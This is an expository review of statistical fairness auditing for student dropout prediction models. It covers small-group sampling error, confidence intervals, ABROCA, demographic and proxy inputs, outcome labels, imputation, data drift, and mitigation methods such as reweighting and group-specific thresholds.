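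Combining characteristics makes the groups even smaller. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) divides the Portuguese polytechnic's dropout records by both gender and international status, and the smallest of the four groups holds 0.68 percent of the students, or about 30 of roughly 4,400. If they dropped out at the overall rate of 32 percent, the group would have about ten dropouts, and changing the prediction for one of them would move the group's missed rate by about 10 percentage points.

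## Why gaps measured in small groups are unreliable

A group with ten dropouts is an extreme case of a problem that affects most audits. A college can count exactly how many of last year's dropouts its model missed in each group, but it wants to know how the model will treat next year's students, and last year's are only a sample. The difference between the rate in a sample and the underlying rate is called sampling error, and it tends to be larger in small groups.

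For a rate r measured on n students, the typical size of this error is the standard error, √[r(1 − r)/n]. For the gap between two groups it is

√[r_A(1 − r_A)/n_A + r_B(1 − r_B)/n_B]

In the invented college, the system misses 20 percent of the 300 dropouts in group A and 20 percent of the 100 dropouts in group B. The standard error of the gap is √(0.16/300 + 0.16/100), or about 0.046. About 95 percent of measured gaps fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true gap. So even if the true miss rate were the same for both groups, the college would measure a gap of more than 9 points in about one year in twenty. The sample sizes in the formula are numbers of dropouts, not students, and halving the standard error takes four times as many dropouts.

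### Simulated groups with no real gap

Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026), in *Beyond “Biased or Not”*, used simulated students with known outcomes to measure how large a gap chance alone can produce. They made each student's prediction by copying the outcome and reversing it with a fixed probability. That probability was the same in both groups, so any gap was due to chance. They repeated each setting 100 times and reported the range that held the middle 90 percent of the gaps.

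In one setting with 1,000 students, 10 of them in the smaller group, 30 percent completed the course and 10 percent of predictions were wrong. The gap in the missed rate ranged from −0.115 to 0.188. (The paper calls the missed rate the false positive rate because a positive is a student who completes.) An auditor who ran the test once could have concluded that the model overlooked struggling students in the small group, or that it favored them.

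Seven of the ten students do not complete the course, so the group's missed rate is 0, 14 or 29 percent if the model misses none, one or two of them. The rate among the other 990 students stays close to 10 percent, so the gap is about −10 points if the model misses none of the seven and about +19 if it misses two. Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, likewise attribute distortions in common performance measures to the few values these measures can take in small samples, especially when the groups differ in size.

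The size of the smaller group matters most. In *Bias or Insufficient Sample Size?* (2025), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, the range for a group of ten within 10,000 students was −0.105 to 0.187, almost the same as within 1,000. With 500 students in the smaller group, the range narrowed to between −0.019 and 0.028.

The frequency of the outcome also matters. When only 5 percent of students completed the course, which is realistic for open online courses, the gap in the wrongly flagged rate for a group of ten ranged from −0.12 to 0.902. That range is consistent with a group in which only one student completes, so the group's rate can only be 0 or 100 percent.

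How model quality affects the range of measured gaps depends on the metric. For AUC, a weaker model gives a wider range. The table shows the measured AUC gap for a group of ten among 1,000 students when the true gap is zero.

| Share of each group with the outcome | True AUC | Middle 90 percent of measured gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.6 | −0.561 to 0.404 |
| 40 percent | 0.6 | −0.232 to 0.286 |
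| 10 percent | 0.9 | −0.339 to 0.121 |

The last range is lopsided because a model with an AUC of 0.9 has little room to do better in the small group and a lot of room to do worse. A good model can therefore look biased against a small group by chance more easily than it can look biased in the group's favor.

For the missed and wrongly flagged rates, Choi and colleagues found no consistent effect of the share of wrong predictions. The earlier paper had compared models that were wrong 10 percent and 90 percent of the time and found similar ranges, because r(1 − r) in the standard error formula is 0.09 in both cases. The standard error is largest when r is 0.5, where the range would be about two-thirds wider. So a mediocre model makes these gaps noisier than a good one, which comparing 10 and 90 percent could not have shown.

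The ends of the ranges are approximate because each depends on about five of the 100 runs, and with one dropout among ten students, AUC can change only in steps of about 0.11. For the model with an AUC of 0.9, the lower end fell from −0.339 to −0.554 when the researchers changed only the outcome frequency among the other 990 students, which should have made very little difference.

### Confidence intervals for 3,630 Portuguese students

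A confidence interval is a range of values for the true gap that are compatible with the data. The method used to compute a 95 percent interval captures the true value in about 95 of 100 samples. Choi and colleagues illustrate two methods for computing these intervals with the Portuguese polytechnic's records. They kept only the 3,630 students who had graduated or dropped out, 2,381 women and 1,249 men. Thirty percent of the women and 56 percent of the men had dropped out.

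They trained a logistic regression to predict graduation on 70 percent of the students and tested it on the other 30 percent, about 1,090 students. The seven inputs were previous qualification, the grade for it, admission grade, mother's job, father's job, special educational needs and scholarship status. The model was only an illustration and would make a poor early warning system, since it missed 68 percent of the women and 62 percent of the men who dropped out. Its AUC was 0.722 for women and 0.690 for men.

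For the gap of 6.3 points in missed rates, the researchers used Newcombe's hybrid score method, which works for any difference between two proportions. The first step is to find an interval for each group's rate separately, from l to u. The second is to combine them around the measured gap d:

lower end = d − √[(p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²]

upper end = d + √[(u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the measured rates. The held-out data contained roughly 214 women and 210 men who dropped out, which gives intervals of 61 to 74 percent for women and 55 to 68 percent for men. The combined interval for the difference is −0.028 to 0.153. These are the published figures, so the Newcombe interval is calculated from the held-out students, as it should be.

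AUC is not a proportion of students, so Choi and colleagues used bootstrapping to estimate the uncertainty in the AUC gap of 0.032. They drew a random sample of students with replacement, so some students appeared several times and others not at all. They calculated the AUC gap in that sample and repeated the process 10,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the results, adjusted for skew and for being off-center, ran from −0.004 to 0.069.

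Each of those samples had 3,630 students, the size of the whole dataset, including the 70 percent on which the model was trained, so the published interval is too narrow. The standard Hanley–McNeil approximation for the uncertainty of an AUC gives a margin of about ±0.036 for 3,630 students, which matches the published interval, and about ±0.066 for the held-out students alone. An interval based only on the held-out students would run from roughly −0.03 to 0.10, so the data would still be compatible with no gap, but also with a gap of 10 points.

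Choi and colleagues prefer intervals to p-values because researchers often misread a non-significant p-value as evidence that a model is fair. An interval guards against this only if readers consider its whole width. Choi and colleagues suggest that a wide interval that includes zero could support a cautious reading of the model as fair, which seems to conflict with their warning that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The data on the Portuguese students are consistent with both a model that ranks men and women equally well and one that is clearly worse for men.

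### Why chance inflates ABROCA

With a simple difference, chance is as likely to push the result up as down, so errors tend to cancel over many audits. ABROCA, the area between two groups' ROC curves, adds up absolute differences, so it can never be negative. Even if the true curves are identical, random variation in either measured curve creates some area between them, and averaging over many audits does not remove it.

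Borchers and Baker simulated a model with an AUC of 0.8 in two equally large groups, with no true difference between the groups' ROC curves, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 test students, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. With 100 students, almost every value was above 0.03. An ABROCA of 0.08 in a test of that size is therefore typical of chance alone.

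The inflation was worse when one group or one outcome made up 90 percent of the data, and worst when both did. Many dropout datasets are this imbalanced. In the 44 online courses that Gardner and colleagues studied, ABROCA was larger in courses with few men or few women. Part of that pattern could be chance, because the curve for the scarcer gender is noisier, although the very large enrollments in many of the courses limit how much.

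When the true gap is large, ABROCA is close to the difference in AUC and inflation matters much less, but ABROCA then adds little to what the AUC gap already shows. ABROCA is most useful when the curves cross and the AUC gap is small, which is also when chance crossings are most likely to mislead. Borchers and Baker assumed no genuine crossings in their simulations, so their figures do not show how large a sample is needed to detect one.

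### The randomization test and how many students it needs

If the shape of ABROCA's distribution under chance were known, researchers could calculate p-values by formula. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025) compared simulated ABROCA values with the normal, t, F and Weibull distributions. The Weibull came closest but fit poorly at the extremes, which matter most for significance tests. Borchers therefore proposed a randomization test, which does not assume a particular shape.

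The tutoring audit, *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, tested significance by shuffling group labels, because bootstrap intervals for ABROCA are biased upward near zero. Each shuffle leaves every prediction and outcome unchanged, so the shuffled groups differ only by chance. If the real ABROCA is 0.06 and 200 of 1,000 shuffles give a larger value, the p-value is 0.20, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

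The randomization test limits false alarms, but it can still miss real gaps when the sample is small. Its power is the chance that it detects a real gap, and researchers usually aim for at least 80 percent. In Borchers's study, with 1,000 held-out students split evenly between the groups, the test reached 80 percent power only if the true AUC gap was 0.1 or more. Detecting a gap of 0.05 with that power often required well over 2,000 students. When 90 percent of students belonged to one group or had one outcome, power stayed low even for a gap of 0.1 with 2,000 held-out students.

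Researchers commonly hold out a fifth of their data for testing, so a test set of 1,000 students requires 5,000 students in total, and one of 2,000 requires 10,000. Borchers notes that test sets in higher education research rarely exceed 2,000. The gap of about 0.02 between pupils with and without free school meals was statistically significant because that dataset covered nearly 119,000 pupils. A single college looking for a gap that small among its own students would almost certainly fail to detect it, even if it existed.

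### False alarms and missed bias

When samples are small, auditors who treat any measured gap as bias will often report bias that is absent, while those who wait for statistical significance will often miss bias that is present. Borchers suggests that low statistical power may also explain why studies contradict one another, since audits of similar models can reach different conclusions when their datasets differ in size and mix. This may explain some of the disagreement over gender gaps.

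Findings of no bias also need scrutiny when groups are small. Zambrano and colleagues concluded in 2024 that their tutoring models were not biased against any group, partly because the AUCs of overlapping groups differed by at most 0.033. Choi and colleagues point out that the sample had 831 white students, but only 14 Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander students and four Native American students. With so few students in those groups, the study could have missed a large gap. In another study they cite, Zhang and colleagues described a model as somewhat better for Hispanic students because its AUC was 0.81 instead of 0.80, but the sample had only 18 Hispanic students.

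False alarms about bias matter most if someone acts on them. Choi and colleagues warn that if chance makes a model look worse for the majority, adjusting the model to correct this could introduce a real bias against the minority.

Fixed cut-offs, such as treating any gap above 10 points as unfair, make these errors more likely because they ignore group size. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) tested a 10-point cut-off on court and income data, training a new model on each of 20 random splits of each dataset. For one small group in the court data, the gap exceeded the cut-off in about half the splits, even though the dataset and training procedure stayed the same. For a large group in the income data, the gap was statistically clear but too small to exceed the cut-off.

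### Groups that are merged, dropped or unrecorded

Auditors often leave out small groups. Some studies exclude any group with fewer than ten students, and the tutoring audit required at least 20. These minimums are well below the numbers needed for a reliable comparison, so the figures reported for groups just above them mean little.

Ferrara and colleagues calculated when a group is too small for a test of statistical parity to detect a disparity. If a college flags 30 percent of students overall, the test can detect that a group of ten is flagged too often only if at least six of its members are flagged. If the college flags half of all students, at least nine of the ten must be flagged. If it flags 90 percent, the test cannot detect that a group of fewer than 35 is flagged too often, even if the system flags every member.

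For small groups, they recommend a Bayesian method in place of the usual formula. It starts as if the auditor had already seen one flagged and one unflagged student in each group, then adds the real counts and simulates many underlying rates that fit them. If none of the ten students in a group is flagged, bootstrapping redraws the same ten students and gives a rate of 0 percent every time, so its interval has no width. The Bayesian method gives a range from about 0 to 28 percent. Ferrara and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow and off-center in very small groups, which weakens the case for Choi and colleagues' advice to use bootstrapping when a group cannot be made larger.

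Another option is to multiply each group's gap by its share of the students. This stops tiny groups from setting off alarms, but it also makes serious harm to them nearly invisible. A 50-point gap for a group that makes up 1 percent of students would count as half a point.

Merging small groups makes the figures more stable but the category less meaningful. If an auditor combines 30 Indigenous students with 400 Black students, the result mostly reflects the Black students. Sometimes the college has merged groups before an auditor sees the data. In the Ontario records that McConvey and colleagues used, the category "Unknown Gender" combined students who were non-binary, who had chosen "other", who preferred not to say, or whose gender was missing. It held 154 of 168,550 students, 42 of them in the test data. If half of those 42 went on to fail and the model missed 40 percent of them, the margin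 of error on that rate would be about 21 points either way. Even a precise figure would be hard to interpret, because the category mixes students who declined to answer with students whose gender was missing from the records.

Audits omit other characteristics because colleges record them poorly. McConvey and colleagues left out first-generation status because the college had it for only 47 percent of students, although the model used it as an input. The system could therefore treat first-generation students differently without the audit revealing it.

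Estimating missing group labels works worst for small groups, where the estimates are most needed. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024), on health care algorithms, reports that a common method of estimating race from surname and address had AUCs of 0.61 and 0.77 for the two smallest groups, compared with more than 0.9 for all the others.

### The cost of collecting more data

Choi and colleagues recommend larger groups wherever possible, but they acknowledge the main objection. Many marginalized communities distrust institutions because of past exploitation, such as the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Collecting more data on students from these communities can mean more surveillance, less privacy and less control over how others use their records. In this view, which Choi and colleagues take from Karumbaiah and Brooks, researchers ask the students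 with the most to lose from a biased model to give up the most to help detect the bias.

They reply that researchers who cannot collect more data should bootstrap what they have and report the interval. This avoids new surveillance and is better than reporting a single number. But bootstrapping adds no information about the students, so answering the privacy objection this way means accepting that the audit may be inconclusive. A college that takes this approach should not describe its model as fair to the group.

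Borchers suggests pooling data from several institutions instead. Colleges would not have to ask students any new questions, but they would have to share sensitive records outside the institution and agree on categories. Pooling also works best if the colleges use the same model, because a figure pooled across different models may not be accurate for any of them. A college could combine its own cohorts, but if it enrolled 30 Indigenous students a year and a third of them dropped out, it would need ten years to observe 100 dropouts. It would probably have replaced the model by then.

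## How inputs and outcome definitions create unfairness

A measured gap usually starts with decisions made while building the model, such as which inputs to use, which outcome to predict, how to handle incomplete records and how many past years to train on. More data would make the estimate of the gap more certain, but an audit of the finished predictions does not test those decisions.

### Race, gender and income as inputs

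The best-known dispute over inputs is about Navigate, advising software that EAB sells to colleges. Its risk scores, which more than 500 universities used, estimate how likely a student is to drop out if they stay in their current major. In March 2021, Todd Feathers reported in The Markup that major universities were using race to predict which students would drop out. He had obtained summary data from four large public universities. A follow-up article, *Texas A&M Drops Race from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (2021), reported that the software gave Black students high risk scores at two to four times the rate of white students. Nearly all the universities that The Markup examined used race as an explicit input, and it was a "high impact predictor" in several models. Texas A&M then removed race from its model. Four other universities named in the first article did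 not answer The Markup's questions.

The ratios alone don't show that the scores were wrong. Even a perfect model flags a group with a higher dropout rate more often, and a cut-off can widen the difference, as it did in the audit by Gándara and colleagues. To tell whether Navigate overestimated the risk for Black students, an auditor would need to know which of the students it scored later left.

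Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues (2023), in *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*, argue that colleges should use race, gender, poverty and similar characteristics only to check a model, not as inputs. One reason is that advisers can't act on these characteristics the way they can on absences. Many learning methods also give less weight to an input when the model already uses a related one. A model with both homelessness and attendance as inputs may rely on homelessness and give less weight to attendance, which a school could improve. In some commercial models for schools, a single demographic input accounts for more than a quarter of the predictive power.

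Using a fixed characteristic also makes the score slow to reflect progress. Suppose a school starts a program that helps Black boys stay enrolled. Their attendance and grades improve, but the model keeps adding the old penalty for race until someone retrains it on newer records. A wealthy white student who is failing courses and missing class may also get a low-risk score because students like him usually graduate, so nobody calls him.

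Using one group's race as an input can make a model less accurate for smaller groups whose race it doesn't use. Baker and colleagues imagine schools that punish Black, Native American and Native Canadian students too harshly for minor offenses. Only the Black students are numerous enough for the model to use their race. Once the model uses it, disciplinary records add little to its predictions for Black students. The model may then drop those records, which makes its predictions worse for the other two groups.

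The usual reason for keeping demographic inputs is to improve accuracy, but the evidence that they do so is mixed. Kleinberg and colleagues found in 2018 that models predicting college grades did substantially better with race than without it. In 2020, Yu and colleagues found that demographic inputs made predictions of course grades and grade averages worse. Baker and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the 2020 study had far more non-demographic information.

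The strongest case for keeping protected attributes as inputs comes from *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?* (Yu, Lee and Kizilcec, 2021). The study used records of 93,457 on-campus students and 24,198 students in fully online degrees at a large American public university. Each model used first-term records to predict whether a student would be enrolled a year after starting. One version had all 58 inputs, and the other left out gender, first-generation status, high financial need and underrepresented minority status (defined as being neither white nor Asian). The researchers trained the models on earlier entrants and tested them on students who started in fall 2018, as a college would have to do in practice.

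| Students | Model | Accuracy | Missed rate | Wrongly flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | With the four attributes | 75.8% | 32.7% | 17.6% |
| Online | Without them | 75.6% | 32.9% | 17.7% |
| On campus | With the four attributes | 83.9% | 45.9% | 10.9% |
| On campus | Without them | 83.9% | 45.9% | 10.9% |

These results are for gradient boosting, the better of two methods, and none of the differences is statistically significant. The gaps between groups barely changed either. For on-campus students, error rates in both versions differed between groups on all four attributes, especially the miss rate.

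Yu and colleagues nevertheless recommend keeping the attributes, partly because adding them changed the order of students on the risk list. On campus, first-generation students moved down by an average of 62 places among 14,275, and other students moved up by an average of 27. They call this a compensating effect, because it lowers the predicted risk of a group that has historically dropped out more. A lower predicted risk would help these students in admissions, but in an early warning system it makes them less likely to be flagged for support, even though 17.9 percent of first-generation students in the test group dropped out, compared with 13.5 percent of the others. The shift is too small to matter much in either case.

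They also argue that a model without race can amount to a "colorblind" policy, which ignores racism and so helps to preserve it. Baker and colleagues accept part of this. If a school punishes Black students more harshly and the model uses only the punishments, staff may conclude that badly behaved students drop out, without questioning the punishments. But a list that gives race as the reason for flagging a student can lead staff to blame the student's culture instead. Which mistake is more likely depends on who reads the list, and neither paper includes a test of this.

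Comparisons on four public datasets, including the Open University records and the Portuguese school data, also give little reason to keep demographic inputs. Models that have past grades or activity logs predict about as well without demographic data. On the Open University data, gradient boosting has an F1 score of 0.91 with or without it (F1 combines precision and recall). Yet models that have demographic inputs give them between 8 and 32 percent of the total weight. Leaving them out clearly narrowed the differences in predictions between groups in only one of the four datasets, which covers just 480 pupils.

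Demographic inputs are most tempting early in a course, when little other data is available. Cheng, Pei and Liu (2025), in *Balancing Act*, predicted which of 215 pupils at seven Indiana high schools would score below 3 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement statistics exam, which can earn college credit. Their first models used only background information. After the first review assignment, models that also used records of pupils' practice identified struggling pupils well and treated groups similarly. The evidence for similar treatment is weak, because only about 33 of the pupils qualified for free or cheaper lunches and about 25 were neither white nor Asian. The more general advice is to wait for the first graded work before relying on a score, which delays a college by only a few weeks.

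### How other inputs stand in for race

Removing race from a model can leave much of the gap in place, as removing gender did for the Portuguese mathematics pupils. The invented college shows how. Suppose 160 of the 200 students in group B live in the north of the city, and only 100 of the 1,000 in group A do. Suppose too that where students live makes no difference to their chances within either group. A model with group as its only input would score everyone in A at 30 percent and everyone in B at 50 percent. If the college removes group and uses the district instead, the scores come from the mix of students in each district:

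north: (0.5 × 160 + 0.3 × 100) / 260 = 42 percent

elsewhere: (0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 900) / 940 = 31 percent

The average score is now 40 percent in B and 32 percent in A, so the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 8. With a threshold of 40 percent, the college would flag 80 percent of B and 10 percent of A. Unlike the old model, the new one gives the 100 students from A who live in the north a score that reflects their neighbors' risk, and it underestimates the risk of the 40 students from B who live elsewhere.

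Baker and colleagues call an input like this a proxy variable, meaning that it is related to the outcome only because it is related to the group. They distinguish it from a mediating variable, which is affected by the group's circumstances but also affects the outcome itself. For example, poverty may cause a student to miss school, and missing school makes dropping out more likely for rich and poor students alike. A rough test is whether the input still predicts the outcome within one group. Among poor students, those who are often absent drop out more, so absence is a mediating variable. In the invented college, northern and southern students in group B drop out at the same rate, so the district is a proxy.

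Baker and colleagues would remove proxies and generally keep mediating variables, because staff can act on mediating variables. Real inputs are often a mixture of the two. A disciplinary record, for example, partly reflects what a student did and partly how strictly staff treat students of the same race. Jaquette and Salazar (2026), who study the lists of prospective students that colleges buy, describe a related problem. They use the term "racialized inputs" for search filters that correlate with race because disadvantaged racial groups have historically been shut out of whatever the filter measures. Advanced high school courses would be a similar input to a dropout model if many Black students attended schools that did not offer them.

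Removing race from a model can sometimes make its predictions less fair. Education Week (2024) reported that ACT and SAT scores predict college achievement well and are closely linked to race, but that a low score can be a less accurate guide to whether Black and Hispanic students will earn a degree. If Black students with low scores graduate more often than white students with the same scores, a model that includes race can correct for the difference. A model without race has to give both groups the same prediction, which will be too low for the Black students. The usual advice to leave race out is therefore sound when the recorded outcome is biased, but weaker when the outcome is reliable and another input is biased.

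Removing an attribute can also change little because it was a weak predictor to begin with. This seems to be the main reason at the university Yu and colleagues studied, where they found that the four attributes, in every combination, explained almost none of the variation in who dropped out. The remaining inputs could predict only gender to a meaningful degree, so they were not good stand-ins for the other three attributes.

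### What counts as dropping out

The choice of outcome probably matters more than any single input, because every error-based measure treats the recorded outcome as the truth. Yu and colleagues counted students as dropouts if they were not enrolled one year after they started, in line with the federal measure of retention. This definition groups together a student who failed every course, one with good grades who ran out of money, one who moved to a university nearer home, and one who took a year off to work and came back later. A tutor could help the first, a grant might have kept the second enrolled, and the third may need no help.

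Transfers are a particular problem for two-year community colleges, since many students enroll there intending to move on to a university. *When the Past Misleads* (Yao, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studied 23 such colleges and counted students as retained only if they returned to the same college the next fall. A student who transferred to a university after a strong first year would be labeled as not retained in the training data.

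Models are bad at identifying dropouts, which is one sign that the label mixes different kinds of students. Yu and colleagues report that the predicted risks of students who dropped out varied widely, and that most on-campus dropouts got low risk scores. They suggest that standard college records miss important reasons for leaving. The merged label is probably also part of the explanation, because a student who leaves with good grades looks much like one who stays. Yu and colleagues could not check this because their data did not record why students left.

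If groups leave for different reasons, combining those reasons in one outcome can create unfairness that a comparison of error rates may not reveal. At the invented college, the system flags 80 percent of the dropouts in each group, so it passes that test. Suppose the college then learns which of those dropouts had transferred.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as dropouts | 300, of whom 240 flagged | 100, of whom 80 flagged |
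| Missed rate by the college's label | 20% | 20% |
| Transferred to another college | 30, of whom 24 flagged | 50, of whom 48 flagged |
| Left higher education | 270, of whom 216 flagged | 50, of whom 32 flagged |
| Missed rate among those who left higher education | 20% | 36% |

The system finds nearly all the students in B who transfer, perhaps because they choose an easily recognized set of courses that other colleges accept. These flags offset the students it misses in B who leave higher education altogether, so an auditor with only the college's label would see equal missed rates in the two groups. A better model would not solve the problem, because even one that predicted the label perfectly, with no errors in any group, would still give half of its flags in B to students who were only changing colleges.

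A label can also be wrong because the people who created it were biased. Baker and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which Wolff and colleagues predicted course grades better after adding a demographic input. Their paper did not name the input, but at the conference they said it was race. Among students with the same assignment grades and participation, those from a historically disadvantaged racial group received lower course grades. Baker and colleagues infer that instructors were grading these students unfairly. That is plausible, but a final exam that the model did not include could produce the same pattern. If they are right, the most accurate model will best reproduce the instructors' prejudice, and it will do very well on performance parity. Warning those instructors that the students are at risk would do little to help.

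Measures that don't use outcomes, such as statistical parity and MADD, don't depend on the flawed label, but they cannot show what is wrong with it. The direct remedy is to record why students leave and predict each reason separately. This requires enrollment records from other colleges to identify transfers, and some contact with students who have left. It also splits small groups into smaller ones, whose error rates are less certain.

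### Students with incomplete records

Most models need a value for every input, but student records have many gaps, so many researchers delete any student with a missing value. Anahideh, Nezami and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of this in *Auditing the Imputation Effect on Fairness of Predictive Analytics in Higher Education*, using the same national survey as Gándara and colleagues and again predicting who would earn a bachelor's degree. A third of the students had no answer on their relationship with teachers, a quarter had no figure for student loans, and 7 percent had no first-year grade average. Although each gap was modest, few students had complete records.

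| Group | Students left to train on after deletion | Students with gaps filled in | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 75 | 452 | 17% |
| Multiracial | 32 | 190 | 17% |
| Asian | 95 | 494 | 19% |
| Hispanic | 75 | 357 | 21% |
| White | 712 | 2,923 | 24% |

Deleting incomplete records removed more than three-quarters of all students and a larger share of Black students than white students. The students who remained also seem to be unrepresentative. In the test data, 68 percent of the Black students with complete records had earned a degree, compared with 54 percent when the researchers kept everyone. For Hispanic students, the figures were 76 and 62 percent, and for white students 73 and 72 percent. The complete records therefore make the groups' degree completion rates look much more alike than they are. The complete-record percentages for Black and Hispanic students come from only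 19 and 17 students, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The alternative to deletion is imputation, which fills each gap with an estimate. Anahideh and colleagues tried three methods. The simplest uses the average for all students. The second uses the average of the students whose other answers are most similar. The third, multiple imputation, fills each gap several times with different plausible values and combines the results, which preserves some of the uncertainty.

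All three imputation methods improved accuracy, but they also widened the gap in the share of students predicted to earn a degree, to the disadvantage of Black and Hispanic students. The gap in miss rates also widened, while the gap in wrong flags hardly changed. The choice of method made very little difference. Anahideh and colleagues conclude that imputation improves accuracy but reduces fairness.

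The gaps they compare come from different sets of students. After deletion, the test data held 19 Black students, most of whom had graduated. After imputation, it held 114, with a graduation rate much further below that of white students. Some of the extra unfairness was probably there all along and hidden by deletion, an explanation that fits their numbers at least as well. If so, a college that deletes incomplete records to get a smaller gap improves its audit result but ends up with a worse model, and the deleted students still need predictions when the system goes into use.

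Imputation can still do harm. If the recorded grade average is 2.6 in one group and 3.0 in the whole college, filling that group's gaps with 3.0 makes some struggling students look average, and the system may miss them. Yu and colleagues handled missing grades and test scores differently, by adding an input that marks a value as missing so the model can use the absence as information. This is sensible when the absence means something, such as that a student never took the SAT, but a marker that is much more common in one group can become another stand-in for that group.

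### Old records and changing students

Every model learns from past students, and a college has to choose how far back to go. Feathers reports that EAB trained its models on two to ten or more years of each college's own records. Going back further gives the model more students from small groups to learn from, but earlier students may have differed from current ones, or the same kind of student may now have a different chance of success.

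Yao and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, a change in the mix of students (for example, because more part-time students enroll), from concept shift, a change in the link between inputs and outcomes. Suppose the invented college introduced a scholarship two years ago that cut dropout in group B from 50 to 30 percent. A model trained on ten years of records, with equal numbers of students each year, would learn from data in which the group's average dropout rate is 46 percent, and could flag far too many of the group's students. A model trained on the last two years would learn from data with the right rate, but with only 400 students from the group instead of 2,000.

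Yao and colleagues first simulated 50 years of data to control each kind of shift. With no change over time, adding older years helped a little at first, then stopped helping. Covariate shift alone did no harm. Concept shift made predictions steadily worse as the training data reached further back. When it affected only one of two groups, AUC fell for that group and rose for the other, because each extra year of old records made the model fit the unchanged group more closely. The AUC gap therefore widened as older data were added.

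The researchers then used the records of 1,307,789 students who entered the 23 community colleges in one southern state between 2010 and 2021. For each college, they predicted which of the 2021 entrants would return the following year, first training on recent entrants and then adding earlier years one at a time. The extra years improved the predictions at some colleges and made little difference at others, and at the rest AUC rose and then fell. To estimate concept shift, the researchers compared the outcomes of similar students in the training years and in 2021. They also calculated AUC gaps between four groups defined by gender and underrepresented-minority status. The AUC gap was wider where concept shift differed more between groups (p = 0.002), but differences in covariate shift had no detectable effect on the gap.

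No group did consistently worse across the colleges, so a college can't tell from the results which of its students to worry about. Yao and colleagues also could not determine when adding another year of records stops being useful. They tested on only one year, 2021, in the middle of the pandemic, when older records may have been unusually misleading.

Research on other kinds of student data is less consistent. *When the Past != The Future* (Deho, Liu et al., 2024) found that unfairness grew in proportion to drift (change in the data over time), and that changes in the inputs mattered more than changes in the outcome. This seems to contradict the community college results, but Deho and colleagues measured changes in the outcome itself, whereas Yao and colleagues measured changes in how inputs relate to it. A later paper with several of the same authors, *Is It Still Fair?* (Deho et al., 2025),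 is harder to reconcile with the first. It reports that neither the size nor the direction of drift in the inputs corresponds to the size or direction of the resulting unfairness. It also found that models adjusted to be fair sometimes became seriously unfair on newer data.

If the later result is right, a college can't monitor fairness just by checking whether this year's students resemble last year's. It has to repeat the full comparison of predictions and outcomes for every new class. For a model that predicts whether students return after a year, the outcomes for those who entered in fall 2026 won't exist until fall 2027, and by then advisers will have finished using the list for the 2026 class.

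## What happens when the gaps are adjusted away

A college that finds a gap between groups can try to narrow it through bias mitigation, which means changing a model's data, training or scores. Researchers developed most of these methods for decisions such as lending and hiring, where a favorable prediction benefits the person. In an early warning system, however, the favorable prediction is that a student is on track, and help goes to everyone else. An adjustment that makes a group look better can therefore keep its struggling students from being offered help.

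### Adjusting the data, the training or the scores

Reweighting, which did little to reduce the racial gaps in Gándara and colleagues' random forest, makes some past students in the data count more than others. The weights for the invented college are as follows.

| | Students | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, succeeds | 700 | 0.95 | 667 |
| A, drops out | 300 | 1.11 | 333 |
| B, succeeds | 100 | 1.33 | 133 |
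| B, drops out | 100 | 0.67 | 67 |

After reweighting, dropouts make up a third of each group's total weight. A model with group as its only input would therefore give all 1,200 students a 33 percent risk of dropping out, instead of 30 percent for A and 50 percent for B. With a cut-off of 40 percent, the college would go from flagging all of B to flagging nobody, although half of B still drops out. A real model has other inputs, which reduce the effect.

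Adversarial training changes how the model learns. Pham, Do and colleagues (2024), in *FAIREDU*, describe it as reducing the trace of the sensitive attribute in the predictions while keeping them as accurate as possible. It uses two models. The predictor scores each student, and the adversary tries to guess the student's group from the score. Training then adjusts the predictor to minimize

prediction error − λ × (adversary's error)

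where λ sets how much accuracy the college will give up to confuse the adversary. In the invented college, the system flags 380 students in A and 100 in B, so a flagged student belongs to B 21 percent of the time and an unflagged student 14 percent of the time. The adversary can use that difference. It disappears only when the system flags the same share of each group, so this version pushes the model toward statistical parity. If the adversary also knows who dropped out, the target becomes equalized odds. The invented system already meets that, because B makes up 25 percent of the flagged dropouts and 25 percent of the missed ones.

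Group-specific thresholds change which students are flagged without changing their scores. Suppose another model at the same college uses a cut-off of 50 for everyone and catches 240 of A's 300 dropouts but only 60 of B's 100. Lowering B's cut-off to 40 catches 80 of them, but wrongly flags 25 of B's successful students instead of 10. The advisers' list grows by 35 names. If the advisers can't take on 35 more students, the college has to raise A's cut-off until 35 names drop off. If 15 of those students go on to leave, the share of A's dropouts that the model misses rises from 20 to 25 percent. The college also now flags a student in B who scores 45 but not a student in A with the same score.

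A college can set a different threshold for each group without access to the model itself, which makes this method attractive to a college that bought its model. The college does need to know each student's group when it makes a decision, and it needs the outcomes of past students to set the thresholds.

### Tests on student records

Opoku, Pei and Xing (2025), in *Unveiling Accuracy-Fairness Trade-Offs*, used nine inputs from the records of 25,690 Open University students to predict who would pass a course, counting withdrawal as failure. Without any adjustment, logistic regression was right 75 percent of the time, with an AUC of 0.83. The researchers then compared four adjustments: reweighting, leaving out the sensitive attribute, the disparate impact remover, and calibrated equalized odds, which adjusts the scores.

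Most of the methods kept balanced accuracy near 0.78. This measure averages the shares of passing and failing students whom the model correctly identifies. The disparate impact remover worked best for gender, age and disability, and leaving out the attribute worked best for deprivation. The score adjustment lowered accuracy for age and deprivation and had larger gaps than the other methods, and for disability its gap was the largest of all. This is probably because the method usually evens out the groups by replacing some scores in the better-served group with that group's average, which discards information.

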